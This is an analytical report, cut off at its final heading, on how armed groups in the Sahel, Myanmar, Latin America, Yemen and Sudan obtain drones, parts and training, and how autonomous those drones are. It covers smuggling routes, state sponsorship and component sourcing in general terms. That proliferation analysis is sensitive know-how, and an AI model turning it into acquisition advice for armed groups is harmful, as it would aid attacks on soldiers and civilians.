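A UN special rapporteur reported in 2020 that at least 20 groups had armed or unarmed drones. UNOCT put the number at 65 in 2024, drawing on ongoing research by the scholars Chávez and Swed into armed groups' use of drones. Daily Maverick (2025) gave a figure of 57, from work by Chávez and others. A fall from 65 to 57 is unlikely while drone use was spreading, so the two figures presumably rest on different definitions, and the totals are not a reliable measure of growth. In each total, a gang that once filmed a rival's compound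 also counts the same as a group that bombs army posts every month.

### The Sahel

The UN survey closed about half a year before the first documented drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel. In September 2023, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, used a quadcopter to drop two home-made bombs on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Lyammouri and Milnes counted 245 drone incidents involving armed groups between September 2023 and 3 July 2026, in seven countries in and around the Sahel.

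Three other groups began drone strikes after JNIM. A coalition of Tuareg-led separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), started in northern Mali in July 2024. Islamic State's West Africa branch, which fights mainly in Nigeria, started in December 2024, and Islamic State's Sahel branch in January 2026.

ACLED, an organisation that records conflict events, counted 187 JNIM drone attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026, according to data obtained by Corey-Boulet and colleagues. It counted another 48 by the FLA and its predecessors and 15 by Islamic State's West Africa branch, for a total of 250. That is only five more than the 245 incidents Lyammouri and Milnes had counted four months earlier. Attacks continued during those months, so the two datasets probably use different rules for what to include.

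Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine where the groups had bought their drones, but experts told them that fighters acquired commercial models, had them smuggled into the desert and refitted them for attack. An FLA spokesman declined to say which types his group used. By contrast, CAR could link some of the jihadists' rifles to the states that had lost them.

Analysts identify the drones and tactics largely from videos, many of them released by the groups themselves, and from press reports and social media. These sources work well for recognising a type of aircraft or confirming a strike on a known building, but less well for attacks that nobody filmed. Even a well-documented raid can leave basic facts in doubt. After Islamic State fighters attacked the military airfield in Niger's capital in January 2026, satellite images confirmed damage to at least three hangars, but sources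 still disagree about whether the group's drones struck anything or only watched and guided the attack.

Lyammouri and Milnes concluded that a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, probably keeps these groups from doing greater damage. They note that the groups have used every advanced tactic at least once, but none in volume. JNIM relies heavily on dropping bombs, which lets the drone return, whereas a one-way strike destroys it. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024 while developing the same skills, far more than a group without a factory or a state sponsor can obtain.

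The paper supports the argument with a model based on published Ukrainian figures for training hours, drones lost in practice and support staff. The model adjusts these figures with ten factors for Sahelian conditions, such as heat, dust and access to simulators, then works backwards from each attack to the preparation it would have needed. It estimates about three months of preparation for JNIM's first bombing and about fourteen for a cross-border assault in June 2025. For the claimed swarm of about 25 drones at Gao in March 2026, it estimates that training alone would have required roughly 180 drones.

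No one has counted any group's stock, so the conclusion depends on how well experience at Ukrainian training schools applies in the Malian desert. Some of the same evidence also points to a shortage of people. The FLA's footage of the Kidal offensive shows only four drone strikes, which has been attributed to limits on operators and reliability as well as equipment. The FLA also chose which footage to publish. Reports on JNIM differ. Lyammouri and Milnes describe a group that increasingly favours bomb drops, while analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that it had stepped up one-way strikes in 2026. If JNIM is using up more aircraft, its supply may have improved since the spring. A shortage of drones plausibly limits these groups, but the evidence does not clearly separate it from a shortage of good pilots.

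### Myanmar

Myanmar's resistance groups have gone further in making their own drones. War spread across the country after the military coup of February 2021. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that Myanmar has since had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups. The study attributes the rapid adoption to easily bought commercial components, publicly available knowledge, informal networks for sharing that knowledge, and improvised workshops.

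Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group gives a similar account in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert assessments. Resistance groups adapted cheap commercial multirotor drones, built fixed-wing ones by hand, and used both against the army's bases and supply lines. He says drones played a key part in the resistance's unprecedented gains. The army has since recovered some ground with Chinese and Russian support, which has reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it.

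Horsey ranks Myanmar as the most active drone theatre after Ukraine, but the introduction to the same collection puts more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. Both can be true only if they measure different things. Horsey may be counting the army's flights, and reconnaissance as well as attacks. Any ranking of countries by drone use needs similar caution, because it depends on what is counted.

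The evidence from Myanmar is strongest on who flies drones, where, and against what, all of which Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo analysed. Incident records can show that home production is widespread, and photographs can show what a workshop makes. But to find out who sold a particular motor or circuit board, an investigator needs the part itself, with its markings intact, and a seller who keeps records.

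### Mexico and Colombia

Horsey and colleagues report that criminal groups in Latin America use drones against the state, each other and civilians, and to watch smuggling routes. As early as 2002, Colombian forces recovered nine model aeroplanes from FARC, then the country's largest guerrilla movement, which had apparently used them to smuggle drugs.

*Drone Warfare*, by the private intelligence consultancy Grey Dynamics, reports that Mexican cartels have armed large commercial drones and that Colombian guerrillas used small consumer models for at least 250 strikes in one recent year. Lyammouri and Milnes found about as many in the Sahel and its neighbours over almost three years. The comparison is rough because the two counts may have used different thresholds.

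Four of the five governments from the Americas in the UNOCT survey reported commercial purchase of drones, and four reported illicit manufacture. Mexico was one of the five, but three of the others asked to remain anonymous, so the survey has no specific findings on Colombia. Some South American officials had also seen groups use 3D printers to make parts and bomb-release devices, but the researchers found little evidence that this was widespread.

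Recognising a drone model from wreckage or video identifies its manufacturer but not the shop, the buyer or the country of sale, and the large consumer brands sell almost everywhere. In Mexico, it may also be unclear who flew the drone. Small Wars Journal published a map in February 2026 of attacks "attributed to" the cartels, but any attribution based on an attack's location or a gang's own video is an inference. The region's drones look commercial, and the survey answers are consistent with that, but we can't tell from a count of strikes whether one importer or many separate buyers supplied them.

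### From whole drones to parts

The Islamic State quadcopters that CAR traced were finished products with serial numbers. At the meetings in January 2023, one government with long experience of drone attacks said it had not seen a factory-made drone for two or three years. Attackers on its territory wanted aircraft that could cross a border, so they built their own. In one recent attack, they had used an aircraft made with wood and a lawnmower engine, with no parts from a drone maker.

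Colombian guerrillas and most Sahelian groups still appear to start with a finished commercial drone and modify it, while Myanmar's resistance both modifies commercial drones and builds its own from scratch. Conflict Armament Research's *Faster, Higher, Further* (2026) covers commercial purchases and modifications that improve drones' performance. It recommends long-term field monitoring and supply-chain investigation, alongside coordinated action by governments and industry.

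Groups that use one-way attack drones have a further reason to buy parts. Every successful strike destroys the drone, so a group that attacks often needs a steady supply of cheap replacements, and few groups can make every part. Conflict Armament Research found in 2020 that Yemen's Houthis, who also receive military supplies from Iran, made some drone components themselves and obtained the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

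Parts are harder to trace than whole drones. A finished quadcopter has one serial number and perhaps an activation record, both of which are missing from an aircraft that a group has assembled. Investigators must instead trace each part that still has a legible mark separately, and the parts may lead to different makers, distributors and countries. A strike may also destroy the marks.

Sellers are also less likely to notice a suspicious order, because motors and batteries go into many ordinary products. The World Customs Organization has recently given drones their own codes in the customs classification system, but a general-purpose motor can still cross a border classified simply as a motor. UNOCT also cites several CAR investigations in which unclear licensing rules helped multipurpose components reach military users.

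A European civil aviation authority tried to buy parts from open online sources and assemble a large drone. It concluded that the electric motor was the most important component to control, because the alternatives required much more money and skill. Its officials also noted that almost any product contains electric motors. Motors are therefore among the hardest components to restrict without burdening many lawful buyers.

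Specialised parts are easier to control. They have fewer makers and customers, so unusual orders stand out. The jet engine bound for a Turkish phone shop should have raised suspicion. Investigators can also trace parts that survive an attack. After missile attacks in north-east Syria in 2021 and 2022, probably launched from drones, Conflict Armament Research identified the European Union company that had made the missiles' electromagnetic brakes. The stated use of the brakes was in medical vehicles. The missiles were Turkish-made, not home-built by an armed group, but the case shows that investigators can trace a marked, uncommon component to a named supplier and a false or broken promise about its use.

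### How the skills spread

A third of the governments in the UNOCT survey had seen armed groups cooperate to acquire drones, with examples from the Middle East, South America, and West and Central Africa. Groups can help each other with plans, money, remote advice or a visit from a technician. In a 2023 statistical analysis, Chávez and Swed found that the best predictor of whether an armed group takes up drones was a tie to another group that already used them. They inferred that the technology and tactics spread through these relationships.

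The finding is a correlation, and other factors could explain part of it. Allied groups often share a sponsor, which could supply drones to both. They may also adopt drones independently because they fight the same army on similar ground. A group that already wants drones may seek out an ally that has them. Recent cases mostly fit Chávez and Swed's account, though few prove that one group passed a particular skill to another.

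Islamic State is the clearest example of a group deliberately teaching others to use drones. UN experts reported in 2025 that it had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its affiliates in West Africa and the Sahel. Its Sahel branch made its first confirmed use of drones in January 2026, in a coordinated assault on an airfield that was more ambitious than the West Africa branch's first drone attack a year earlier. The timing suggests the training may have helped, but Corey-Boulet and colleagues do not say which fighters the trainers taught, and they describe Islamic State's drone use in the region as cruder than that of its rivals.

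GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria, al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen among the groups that modelled their drone programmes on Islamic State's. These groups did not necessarily receive lessons from Islamic State. A representative of Yemen's government told UNOCT that the Houthis might already be sharing drone knowledge and materials with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, though that government is at war with the Houthis and has reason to stress such links. Both accounts could be true, since a group can learn from both a neighbour and videos.

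In Mali, a spokesman for the separatist FLA told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had given the group a 30-day training course outside the country in 2023. The group first used one-way attack drones about ten months later. The FLA denied that Ukrainians had taken part in its operations. Ukraine's foreign ministry has rejected accusations that Kyiv supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel, and the reporters could not establish who had given the training.

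It is less clear whether the FLA passed these skills to JNIM. The two groups are allies. In *Developments in the Sahel* (Rassler and Hummel, 2026), the journalist Wassim Nasr described an agreement, more than a year old, to fight together in the north and keep up pressure on the army in the south. OFCS's *La guerra ha evolucionado en el Sahel, y la nueva amenaza vuela* says joint operations and former FLA members probably sped up JNIM's progress. The dates are consistent with this, since the separatists were using one-way drones in July 2024 and JNIM's first clear one-way strike came in April 2025. But JNIM had been dropping bombs from drones for ten months before the separatists' first drone attack, so knowledge could have travelled in either direction. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian course.

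The spread seems to be getting faster. Goxho (2026) argues that knowledge now moves from Ukraine to the Sahel more quickly than it moved among jihadist groups at Islamic State's peak. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the time between one group adopting a capability and another doing so had fallen to as little as two months.

If Chávez and Swed are right, controls on goods can do more to limit how many drones a group flies than to stop it from starting. A group can start with someone to explain how to use drones and a few quadcopters, which are easy to buy or smuggle. Nigeria tightly controls imports of commercial drones, but Islamic State's West Africa branch still attacks the Nigerian army with cheap quadcopters, according to Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. That branch has carried out far fewer drone attacks than JNIM. The import rules may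 be part of the reason, but so may the branch's later start and weaker skills. Its fighters also operate around Lake Chad, where they can buy from markets in several countries.

Controls affect sustained campaigns more, because these campaigns use up drones in both training and combat. If the Sahelian groups really are short of drones, intercepting a shipment of a hundred would deprive them of months of practice or prevent a series of attacks. It would have little effect on a group that can buy replacements nearby.

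Several governments told UNOCT that they also wanted to stop experts from travelling to teach armed groups. UN guidelines say that it may be impossible to prevent the transfer of knowledge entirely, but that laws against possessing bomb-making knowledge have helped to convict bomb makers. Such laws only work where police can make arrests, which they can't do in much of northern Mali. Trainers are easier to catch when they cross borders. When an armed group allies with one that uses drones, customs services and distributors in neighbouring countries have reason to check drone orders more closely before the first attack.

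## How do drones pass from states to armed groups?

A government may supply an armed group with drones on purpose, directly or through another country, or its forces may lose them through capture, theft or abandonment. Guards and inventories can reduce losses, but they can't stop deliberate supply. To prevent that, other governments have to put pressure on the supplier, the transit countries and the companies whose parts go into the aircraft.

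### Iran and the Houthis

The Houthis seized Yemen's capital in 2014 and have been under a UN arms embargo since April 2015. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, published in 2026, covers more than 800 missile and drone parts from cargoes seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. However, according to a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, all of these parts came from one cargo, which Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted in June 2025. If so, the sample comes from a single very large delivery and cannot show how the traffic changed over time. The parts belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them types of missile, so the study is more useful for understanding how the supply works than for understanding drones in particular.

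The strongest link to Iran is the labelling. The weapons came in pieces, with coded labels that matched each component to a missile. The labels followed standard patterns and used Iranian names, such as "358" for a missile the Houthis call "Saqr". CAR concluded that they were probably assembly instructions. CAR's head of research, Rob Hunter-Perkins, called the packages "DIY kits" and said that they made shipments harder to detect (AlTaher 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*). Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so the suppliers were not just sending old stock.

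CAR could link only about 40 of the 800 parts, or 5 per cent, to Iranian production. According to the passages in The Jerusalem Post, the parts carried the brands of companies with headquarters in at least 16 countries and territories. AlTaher wrote that the rest of the parts came from 16 other countries, but Iran is one of the 16, and a brand does not show where a part was made or who sold it. CAR had also established through earlier traces that some components in such weapons were counterfeit, so the company named on a part may never have handled it. CAR was still tracing the parts when the study came out.

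The 5 per cent figure is compatible with Iranian supply. A missile contains many small electronic parts and only one airframe, so a count of components consists mostly of the items Iran is most likely to buy abroad. CAR has long found that Iranian weapons depend on foreign technology. Many of these parts may have been diverted twice, first from civilian trade into Iran's weapons programme and then to Yemen.

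The US Defense Intelligence Agency reached a similar conclusion by another method. Its report *Seized At Sea* (2024) compares photographs of weapons from two seizures in January 2024 with missiles that Iran had displayed and debris from Houthi attacks, and judges that the similarities strongly indicate Iranian origin. It also counts at least 20 Iranian smuggling vessels that the United States and its partners had intercepted since 2015. The United States was fighting the Houthis at the time and had an interest in the finding, but it published the photographs, so other specialists can check the comparison.

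The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) gives a more cautious account. It describes the June 2025 cargo as more than 750 tonnes of ammunition and equipment, including missiles with characteristics "similar to" those of Iranian weapons. The cargo also held manuals in Farsi and Iranian police DNA kits. The Panel was cautious partly because its members had not inspected the cargo when they wrote the report, and the UN had not yet appointed the Panel's arms expert. Of the 87 official letters the Panel sent during the inquiry, 55 were still unanswered in August 2025.

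Iran says it supports the Houthis politically but denies helping them obtain weapons, according to a TRENDS MENA article on an earlier UN report. That report did not confirm American and Saudi allegations that Iran was directly involved, and focused on parts the Houthis had bought from European and Asian companies through intermediaries.

The labelled kits make the denial hard to accept. Smugglers could obtain a motor or a circuit board without a government's help, but somebody with access to Iranian missile production had to sort, label and pack complete sets of parts for ten kinds of missile. Repeated deliveries over about a decade are also hard to explain as theft. The seizures do not show who in Tehran approved a shipment, and nobody has published an order approving one. However, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen heard from confidential sources that missile and drone operatives of Hezbollah,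 the Lebanese group backed by Iran, were still advising the Houthis in Yemen.

### What the Houthis buy and build themselves

Drone parts also reach the Houthis through ordinary container traffic. In January 2025, Yemeni customs officers found five drone engines and five flight controllers in a consignment from China whose papers listed fabrics. In May, UN inspectors in Djibouti checked four containers from China bound for Hudaydah, a port under Houthi control, and found drones, complete kits and components in two of them. In July, officers at Aden opened containers that were supposed to hold building materials and found mostly undeclared goods, including carbon-fibre fabric for drone wings and connectors for sensors. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen noted that nobody had tried to hide these goods, because the ship had been heading for Hudaydah until air strikes there forced it to divert.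 Similar cargoes had presumably landed at Hudaydah before.

Seizures at Aden rose in the same period, but smuggling had not necessarily grown. Ship calls there increased from 187 in the first half of 2024 to 265 in the first half of 2025. Some of the new arrivals carried goods meant for Houthi territory, so customs officers were seeing more of a trade that had previously gone elsewhere.

Buyers are hard to identify even after a seizure. One container, declared as school supplies, held goods for about 50 companies, along with undeclared equipment for tracking ships. The person named on the papers often only arranges delivery for the real owners. Re-exports also make buyers harder to trace. Wolf-Christian Paes, a former member of the UN Panel, told Gornall (2026), in *The supply chains and gaps in export controls*, that companies had legally exported components to China, where other sellers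 re-exported them and smugglers took them into Yemen. A European manufacturer would have known only of a lawful sale to a Chinese customer. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* adds that some of the traders who carry parts across the Red Sea may not know their cargo is illicit.

Researchers disagree about how far the Houthis still depend on Iran. CAR read the Iranian labels as evidence that the Houthis could not yet make advanced missiles and drones themselves. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict across borders, says the group now makes many of its systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts, and kept its supply going through major air strikes in 2024 and 2025. Khabar News Agency (2026), a Yemeni outlet hostile to the Houthis, reported in November that the UN Panel had also found that local manufacture and assembly were expanding with the help of commercial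 electronics.

Much of the disagreement comes from the evidence each study uses. Seized cargoes contain only what the Houthis had to import, so studying them will always make the group look dependent, while studying workshops and commercial imports will give the opposite impression. Dependence also varies by weapon. A small drone needs a frame, a motor and electronics, all on general sale, and CAR established years ago that the Houthis made some drone parts themselves. A medium-range ballistic missile needs far more. Fabian Hinz, an analyst at CAR, names the Iranian Kheybarshekan as one that Tehran has been willing to share, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*.

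The same article describes Houthi research that builds on Iranian technology, including using hydrogen power to extend the range of uncrewed craft. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had recorded a seizure of hydrogen cylinders alongside missile components in August 2024. If such work succeeds, intercepting Iranian shipments will become less useful, and Paes warned that blocking supplies from Iran alone might not end the threat. The Security Council renewed its sanctions on the Houthis in November 2026 (Hilotin, *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen's Houthis*).

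The Houthis have themselves become suppliers. Somali forces have seized drones and explosives from Yemen and arrested people involved in the trafficking. Official sources told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that a detained go-between had described two Houthi engineers travelling to Somalia to teach al-Shabaab, the country's main jihadist group, how to make bombs and adapt drones. Investigators found material in his possession that supported his account. He also said he had helped nearly 400 Somalis travel to Yemen for military and ideological training. Al-Shabaab could already use drones for surveillance, and the Panel believed it was trying to develop drone attacks with Houthi help. An embargo aimed at Iranian deliveries to Yemen might not stop drones that the Houthis built and sent to Somalia.

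### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The drones in Sudan carried fewer clues to their origin. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation, have been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. The RSF's first reported use of a one-way attack drone was on 9 April 2024, against the city of Gedaref. A person who examined one of these drones told Human Rights Watch that someone had apparently scratched off the serial numbers of its components on purpose. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter inspected the remains of at least two drones of another model and found all their serial numbers missing too.

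When weapons analysts have no identifying numbers to send to a manufacturer, they compare designs. *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, which Ball wrote for Armament Research Services, a consultancy that identifies munitions, does this for two models the RSF had used. Both had been on display at a military exercise that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) held with Malaysia in February 2023. One model also matches the general design of three aircraft in a 2021 satellite image of an Emirati drone test site. It appears to carry a warhead made by a subsidiary of EDGE Group, the Emirati state-owned arms company, and its engine resembles the one in a drone that EDGE openly promotes.

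Ball concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that EDGE and its subsidiaries made both models. The published evidence is stronger for the model with the Emirati warhead. The evidence for the other, which has carried an ordinary mortar round, is mainly its display at the exercise. A country can show foreign equipment at its own exercises, so this second identification is less certain.

Knowing who made the drones does not show who delivered them. Ball thought it very likely that the UAE had supplied them directly. The best physical evidence of a route through the UAE is for another weapon, a small bomb dropped by drones. People who captured crates of these bombs from the RSF photographed markings that named the UAE armed forces as the intended recipient, and Human Rights Watch reported that an EDGE subsidiary had a contract to import them. The crates are strong evidence that the bombs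 passed through Emirati hands, but they do not show who sent them to Sudan. No comparable documents are known for the one-way drones.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Sudan found "reasonable grounds" to believe that people and entities in the UAE, among other countries, had facilitated the RSF's operations. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require. According to Ball, the mission also found that some of the equipment passed to the RSF was consistent with earlier exports to the UAE. Daily Maverick's *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes, UN probe* (2026) reported the mission's view that foreign support was helping both sides strike distant civilian areas with drones.

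The UAE denied any involvement. Ata's *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* reports that the country's mission in Geneva said it had provided no arms "to any party in Sudan" since the war began, and asked investigators to apply consistent standards of evidence. The UAE also called for the UN arms embargo, which covers only Darfur, to apply to the whole of Sudan.

The UAE's denial does not explain how the RSF got crates marked for Emirati forces. If the government did not send them, someone else diverted them, either before or after they reached the UAE. The UAE would then have lost control of military imports, and the exporting governments would have good reason to ask it to account for the rest. The mission refers to individuals and entities, which allows for either explanation.

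### Military drones disguised as civilian cargo

Most of the parts that the Houthis import fit in a carton, but smugglers have also tried to move large military drones through commercial ports. In July 2024 Italy's customs agency and financial police announced that they had seized parts of two Chinese-made military drones at the port of Gioia Tauro. The senders had disguised the parts as wind turbine components and were shipping them in containers from China to Libya, which has been under a UN arms embargo since 2011. Each assembled aircraft would have weighed more than three tonnes and had a wingspan of about 20 metres.

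Press reports linked the cargo to Khalifa Haftar, whose forces control eastern Libya. The Italian announcement identified the cargo and its destination but did not specify whether a government, a company or a private broker had arranged the sale. A few months earlier, Canadian police had charged two former employees of the UN's civil aviation agency with conspiring to sell Chinese drones and other military equipment to Libya. Those charges concerned 2018 to 2021 and do not identify who arranged the Italian shipment.

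The drone wings could pass as turbine blades because the two are similar in shape, size and material, and a shipping document alone would not reveal the difference. A drone's country of manufacture is weak evidence of state sponsorship. In this case, a Chinese company may have sold the aircraft to a customer who promised to use them elsewhere, or officials may have known the destination.

### Capture, theft and abandonment

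Armed groups have taken large quantities of ordinary weapons from states. The Taliban's seizure of equipment that the United States and its allies had given to Afghan forces was probably one of the largest diversions in recent history, according to Conflict Armament Research. The Houthis also built up their arsenal partly by seizing weapons from the Yemeni military (Abdelrahman 2026, *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis' Missile and Drone Arsenal*). But few governments in the UN survey reported losing drones this way.

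The numbers are low partly because small drones are easy to buy, and partly because a captured drone is often less useful than a captured rifle. Anyone who picks up a rifle can use it, but a drone that soldiers have shot down is usually wreckage, and a one-way drone is destroyed when it hits its target. The Houthis have brought down several large American surveillance and strike drones and displayed the remains. They can study the pieces and perhaps reuse some, but they cannot fly the drones. Even an intact large drone is of little use without its control station, spare parts and trained crew.

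Abandonment is more useful to an armed group because a retreating army may leave behind a complete set of working equipment. Armies rarely abandon equipment, but they do so on a large scale when a base falls or a government collapses, so a survey of 21 states could easily miss it. Armed groups can also steal intact drones from a store, but only if it holds drones worth stealing.

The survey probably undercounts losses as well. Officials may be less willing to report thefts than online purchases by militants, because a theft is their own side's failure. Many armies also treat small drones as consumables. When one disappears during a flight, its unit may record a crash without looking for it, and a soldier who sells one can claim that it crashed. Field tracing cannot easily fill the gap, because a quadcopter that an army bought from a shop may carry nothing to distinguish it from a civilian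 one.

### Has the war in Ukraine leaked drones?

Ukraine and Russia both build drones in very large numbers. Ukraine made roughly 2.2 million in 2024, and if one in ten thousand of those had gone to an armed group, the group would have received 220 drones. Lyammouri and Milnes thought the training for the Gao attack required about 180. Diverting even a tiny share of production could therefore matter a great deal in the Sahel.

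The best-known allegations, however, concern deliberate help from Ukraine's intelligence service. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing unnamed sources, reported that the service had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones to Syrian rebels shortly before they overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. If the account is accurate, Ukraine, which wanted to hurt Assad's ally Russia, gave the rebels skilled pilots as well as drones.

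In Mali, the public evidence of Ukrainian support for separatists consists largely of statements. After separatists ambushed Malian soldiers and Russian mercenaries in July 2024, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said the rebels had received necessary information, "and not just information". This amounts to an acknowledgement of some assistance, but it does not establish that Ukraine supplied drones. Mali cut diplomatic relations with Ukraine within days, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected the accusation of support. A separatist spokesman later claimed that Ukrainians had trained his group in 2023, but this remains unconfirmed.

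Volunteers could also take skills home. The newsletter *Intelligence Online* reported in July 2025 that Ukrainian and Mexican security services were looking into whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. An inquiry does not show that any of them did. Such a transfer would be particularly hard to prove, since skills can't be traced by serial number and a pilot may have learned the same techniques from videos or another group.

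In none of these accounts did investigators trace a recovered drone to a particular Ukrainian or Russian unit. CAR did find brands from companies in both countries in the Houthi cargo, according to The Jerusalem Post. But a brand name doesn't show that a part was lost in battle, because a distributor could have sold it years earlier. There is also little reason to smuggle basic FPV drones out of a war zone when groups can buy the same motors and frames from civilian sellers. Specialised equipment developed for the front, such as links that resist jamming, would be more worth smuggling.

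### Weapons that no shop sells

State support makes the most difference at long range. XCEPT reports that the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away. No group that relies on consumer quadcopters has come close to that range. A long-range drone needs a suitable engine, a warhead, reliable navigation and people who know how to put them together, and a sponsor can provide all of these. The RSF went from having no reported one-way attack drones to striking cities with them, without first building its own drone industry.

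More governments are acquiring long-range drones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones much faster than before. Better guidance and engines are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles, which makes them harder to regulate. Existing export-control arrangements cover only some of these systems, and no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones. Each government that acquires long-range drones could pass them to an allied armed group, or lose them if its army collapses.

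## How much autonomy do armed groups have, and how would they get more?

Most armed groups that use drones still fly them by hand. The main exceptions are groups with a state sponsor, whose long-range drones can follow a stored route with nobody steering. Some ambiguous evidence suggests that fighters are using software that follows a target. There is no confirmed case of an armed group's drone choosing its own target or coordinating with other drones, though a few states' drones now do both to a limited degree.

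| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Armed groups by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steers throughout, by radio or cable | Keeps the aircraft steady | Routine in many countries |
| Pre-programmed flight | Enters a destination before launch | Flies there | The Houthis almost certainly, a few others probably |
| Target following | Picks out the target | Keeps it in view or steers towards it | Possible in Mali, unconfirmed |
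| Target selection | Sets limits, such as an area | Picks the target | No confirmed case |
| Coordination between drones | Gives the group a task | The drones share information and divide the work | No confirmed case |

The scale measures how independently a weapon operates, not how dangerous it is. A drone that carries a large warhead to stored coordinates can kill far more people than a small drone that follows a moving car.

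### The evidence for each level

Armed groups have improved mainly by training better pilots. Among the Sahelian attacks that Lyammouri and Milnes graded, the estimated share flown by basic operators fell from about 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025. Criminal groups in Latin America also use drones to drop bombs. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* (2026) describes footage of a bomb falling towards security forces during a raid by about 2,500 police officers and soldiers.

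Some newer drones look more autonomous than they are. Jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones because they trail a thin cable instead of using a radio link, but a person still steers them. Mali's separatist Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) has had such drones since July 2025. Fibre-optic drones account for less than 2 per cent of attacks in the region.

Pre-programmed flight is common in state arsenals. Most of Russia's Geran drones, which are versions of Iran's Shahed, fly to stored coordinates without human control, according to Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026). The Houthis' longest-range drones almost certainly fly most of the way on stored routes too, because a pilot's radio signal can't reach that far without relays or a satellite link. Some of the one-way drones that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces have used against distant cities probably do the same. Drones that fly this way can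 hit a fuel depot or an airport, but not a vehicle that has moved since launch.

Weapons that follow a target are older than AI. The shooter of a heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile picks the aircraft, and the missile steers itself to it. Small drones now do something similar with a camera and image-recognition software. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, dates Russia's first use of such drones to 2023. These drones could keep homing on a target after losing contact with the pilot, but in June 2025 they still could not tell targets apart without human help.

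The best hint that an armed group has target-tracking software comes from the FLA's videos. Lyammouri and Milnes write that the footage shows operators "adjusting the lock" after a first hit, to strike the target again as it moves for cover. That could describe tracking software, or a pilot keeping the camera on the target by hand. They treat it as a sign of skilled flying. Someone would have to examine one of the drones to settle the question.

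Armies have only recently begun using drones that select their own targets. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Experts told the newspaper that the AI system, rather than a human commander, had made the final decision to strike. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a NATO-backed Swedish drone did so in September, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

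None of the armed groups discussed so far has shown anything comparable. Based on consultations with governments in 2022 and 2023, UNOCT described AI as a serious concern if armed groups built it into their drones, but judged that advanced military capabilities were beyond many of them. That assessment is more than two years old, and the record of state use has changed a great deal since.

### The "swarm" at Gao

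On 11 March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in northern Mali. News reports and online analysts called it a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes do too, but explain in a footnote that they mean only a large coordinated launch. The attack does not meet the NATO or US Department of Homeland Security definitions of a swarm, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate in flight.

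They do think it fits the lowest tier of a looser American definition, in which one ground station or one lead drone controls the rest. Even that is doubtful, because the journalist Wassim Nasr reported that 18 pilots flew the 25 drones. If neither wave had more than 18 aircraft, every drone in the air could have had its own pilot.

The FLA's drone attack at Gao took a great deal of human work. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training in total, or nearly 480 hours each, and a wider team of about 54 people. The effect was modest. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

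Calling the attack a swarm suggests the wrong remedy. A group with coordination software could repeat it with a handful of people, but a group that relied on 18 trained pilots has to keep them alive and supplied with practice drones. Arrests, casualties and intercepted shipments would all weaken the second group. Lyammouri and Milnes use the word in the same loose sense when they attribute "swarms" to Hezbollah, Hamas and Myanmar's resistance, so the same caution applies there.

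Even Ukraine's drone-coordination software is limited. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian forces had spent much of the previous year using software that lets groups of drones coordinate strikes with little human oversight. This was the first known routine use of the technology in combat. A researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, said it still fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, with hundreds of drones moving together.

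### Islamic State's automated anti-aircraft project

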